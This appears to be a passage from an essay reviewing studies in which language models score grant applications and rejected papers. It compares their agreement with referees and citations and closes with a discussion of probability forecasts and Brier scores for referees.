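In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several language models score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, using the original scales. They scanned the paper applications and translated the Swedish ones into English. The models were open-weight, so a funder could run them on its own computers and keep applications confidential. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest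 correlation, from Google's Gemma 3 27B using only titles and summaries, was 0.33, about 56 percent of the correlation between reviewers.

The 0.33 is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the best of many combinations of model and text. With 142 applications, its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.47.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 2,267 applications made to two UK research councils in 2023. They scored each application up to ten times with slightly different instructions and averaged the results. Gemma 3 27B again did best among six open-weight models.

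| Correlation with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| One outside reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of the outside reviewers | 0.26 | |
| One panel member | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Average of the panel members | 0.17 | |

One reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.24, so it correlates with the reviewers' shared opinion at √0.24, or 0.49. The model's correlation with that shared opinion is 0.19/0.49, or 0.39. By this measure, the model was about four fifths as useful as one more reviewer for estimating what reviewers in general would think. Panel members agreed with each other much more, but they had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

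The model might have done better with complete applications, since Thelwall and colleagues had only two sections of each, and larger models might also do better. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using model scores to help identify the weakest proposals or to replace one reviewer. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses language models to help identify weak proposals. Two experts quickly check the proposals its model rates lowest, and the foundation rejects those that both experts also consider weak.

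### Why agreement is not prediction

In a well-known 1997 study of the Swedish applications, Wennerås and Wold found that women had needed to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced the bias, so agreement with the reviewers is a doubtful goal.

Agreement also reveals very little about later outcomes. Let a be the correlation between the model's scores and the referees' scores, and b the correlation between the referees' scores and later citations. The correlation r between the model's scores and citations can be anywhere in the range

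$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a is 0.26, as in the UK data, and b is 0.2, then r could be anywhere from −0.89 to almost 1. Even if a were 0.6, r could still be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.90.

In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied requests for time on three instruments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where scientists use neutron beams to examine materials. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compare every pair of proposals in each round, then turned its choices into a ranking. That ranking typically correlated at around 0.6 with the human ranking.

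They then checked both rankings against the papers that accepted proposals had produced. Their measure is the average rank of the proposals behind those papers, scaled from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top), so a ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. The model scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 on one instrument, and the model scored 0.54 and the reviewers 0.51 on another.

The model was no worse than human reviewers at finding productive proposals, as Ding and colleagues conclude, but neither was clearly better than chance. Range restriction may have hidden some ability in both. The model was cheaper. At the paper's prices, using it to compare all pairs among 40 proposals would cost about $3.60, while three human reviews of each proposal would cost about $6,600.

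### A model trained on citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to predict citations instead of referees' opinions. They started with Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and trained it on the reviews of 16,861 AI papers. They then rewarded it for rating accepted papers in line with their later citations. The target rating was a fifth of the citation count, capped at 10, so the target for a paper with 30 citations was 6.

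They tested the result on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The correlation with citations was 0.61 for all of these papers and 0.78 for the 1,000 most cited. The 0.61 is more relevant to an editor, because nobody can know in advance which papers will be cited most. But most of the comparisons with other methods use the 1,000 most cited papers.

| Method | Correlation with citations, 1,000 most-cited papers |
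|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.49 |
| Simple model using topic, authors, year, venue and abstract | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given three examples | 0.58–0.61 |
| Qwen2-7B trained only on reviews | 0.68 |
| ReviewGuard | 0.78 |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Human reviewers gave an average rating of 5.3 to the most-cited tenth of the 1,000 papers and 5.1 to the least-cited tenth, with no steady decline in between. These averages suggest a correlation far below 0.49, and studies of other rejected conference papers found correlations of 0.13 to 0.22. Rasool and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 for ReviewGuard on a random fifth of the 2,365 papers. A random sample of that size should have given a correlation much closer to the 0.61 for the whole group.

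The model's training data may also have included information that no referee had. Rasool and colleagues kept the 2,365 papers out of their own training, but they could not check what Qwen2's earlier training had included. Many of the papers were probably online before 2024, along with later work that praised or built on them. One of these papers was MMBench, a widely used test of AI models that has more than 1,600 citations.

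To check whether the model was simply remembering famous papers, Rasool and colleagues looked separately at 218 papers that first became public after June 2024, which they treat as Qwen2's cutoff. The correlation was still 0.65, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. But their own training data ran through 2025, with citations counted in December 2025. The model could have learned which topics became popular in 2024 and 2025 and rated rejected papers on those topics highly, whereas a referee in 2024 would have had to guess which topics would become popular. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that a strict test would require retraining with a cutoff date for both papers and citation counts.

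ReviewGuard's practical benefit is also uncertain. In a separate group of 91 rejected papers, 20 had at least 29 citations. The nine papers the model rated highest included three of those 20, while the nine that human reviewers rated highest included one. Nine papers picked at random would have included about two on average.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a standard benchmark, rather than to predict citations. Small trained models matched or beat leading general ones. Benchmark results depend less on fame than citation counts do, but the study covers only language-processing research.

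### Predictions registered in advance

The surest way to test a model on outcomes that weren't in its training data is to record its predictions before the outcomes occur. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) did this with 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. All 30 had launched after the models' training ended. The researchers collected predictions over three days in the fall of 2025 and posted them publicly before the results were known.

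Predictions from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, and those from most versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. The correlations for three investors with business-school training ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers had a correlation of 0.19. The best model's lead over the managers is too large to be due to chance, but with only 30 projects, its lead over the best investor could be (p = 0.063).

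The models' success does not contradict the Nigerian results, because the tasks are very different. Kickstarter backers respond to a description within weeks, and a model trained on large amounts of human writing may be good at predicting what appeals to people. A firm's profits after three years depend on many events that no description contains. Grant outcomes are more like a firm's profits. The models may also have had a small advantage because GPT-5 wrote the project summaries that everyone used.

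No one appears to have published a comparable test for grant applications, in which current models predict results that are still years away. A funder could start one at little expense by having several models score every application in its next round and hiding those scores from the people making decisions. Five years later, it could compare how well the models' scores and the referees' scores predicted the results.

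### Asking referees for probabilities

Referees' scores are hard to check partly because they are seldom forecasts of a specific result. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, piloted a more testable approach in 2023. Wu and Dworkin describe it in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*.

The proposals were for focused research organizations, nonprofits that each pursue one well-defined technical goal. The organizers and applicants agreed on two specific results each project might achieve. Reviewers estimated how likely each result was if the project was funded, and how large its scientific and social impact would be. After the project ended, a panel of experts would judge the actual impact.

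Reviewers rated impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point meaning twice the impact. This scale leaves room for rare projects that matter far more than the rest, but its ratings can't be multiplied directly by probabilities. A 50 percent chance of a 9 has the same expected impact as a certain 8, because half of 2⁹ is 2⁸. Multiplying the rating by 50 percent, as Wu and Dworkin's formulas do if read literally, gives only 4.5 and would make ambitious projects look much worse than they are.

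Probabilities make a referee's accuracy measurable. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast p and the result x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - x)^2$$

Suppose a referee forecasts whether each of five clinical projects will recruit enough patients within three years.

| Project | Forecast | Recruited enough? | Brier score |
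|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| C | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| D | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| E | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.15 |

Lower scores are better. Someone who gave every project a 50 percent chance of success would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew only that two of the five would succeed, and so gave each a 40 percent chance, would have scored 0.24. The referee did better than both despite being badly wrong about project C.

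Referees also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A referee who believes a project has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Exaggerating to 100 percent to help the project win funding would worsen the expected score to 0.30. But a referee who badly wants the project funded may not care about a slightly worse score several years later.

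Wu and Dworkin describe the method but give no results, and they say forecasting is rare among funders. Open Philanthropy, the only funder they knew to have publicized such forecasts, did not use them directly in its decisions. They also mention a pilot of a similar approach at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

Learning which referees forecast well would take a long time. A funder can check forecasts only for funded projects, and the average referee in the Danish data scored about 35 funded proposals in seven years. With 35 forecasts, chance could easily move a referee's average Brier score by 0.07 in either direction, almost as much as the 0.09 difference between the referee in the example and someone who always said 40 percent. A funder could find out sooner by asking referees to forecast old projects, but then the referees, like the language models, might already know how the projects turned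 out.
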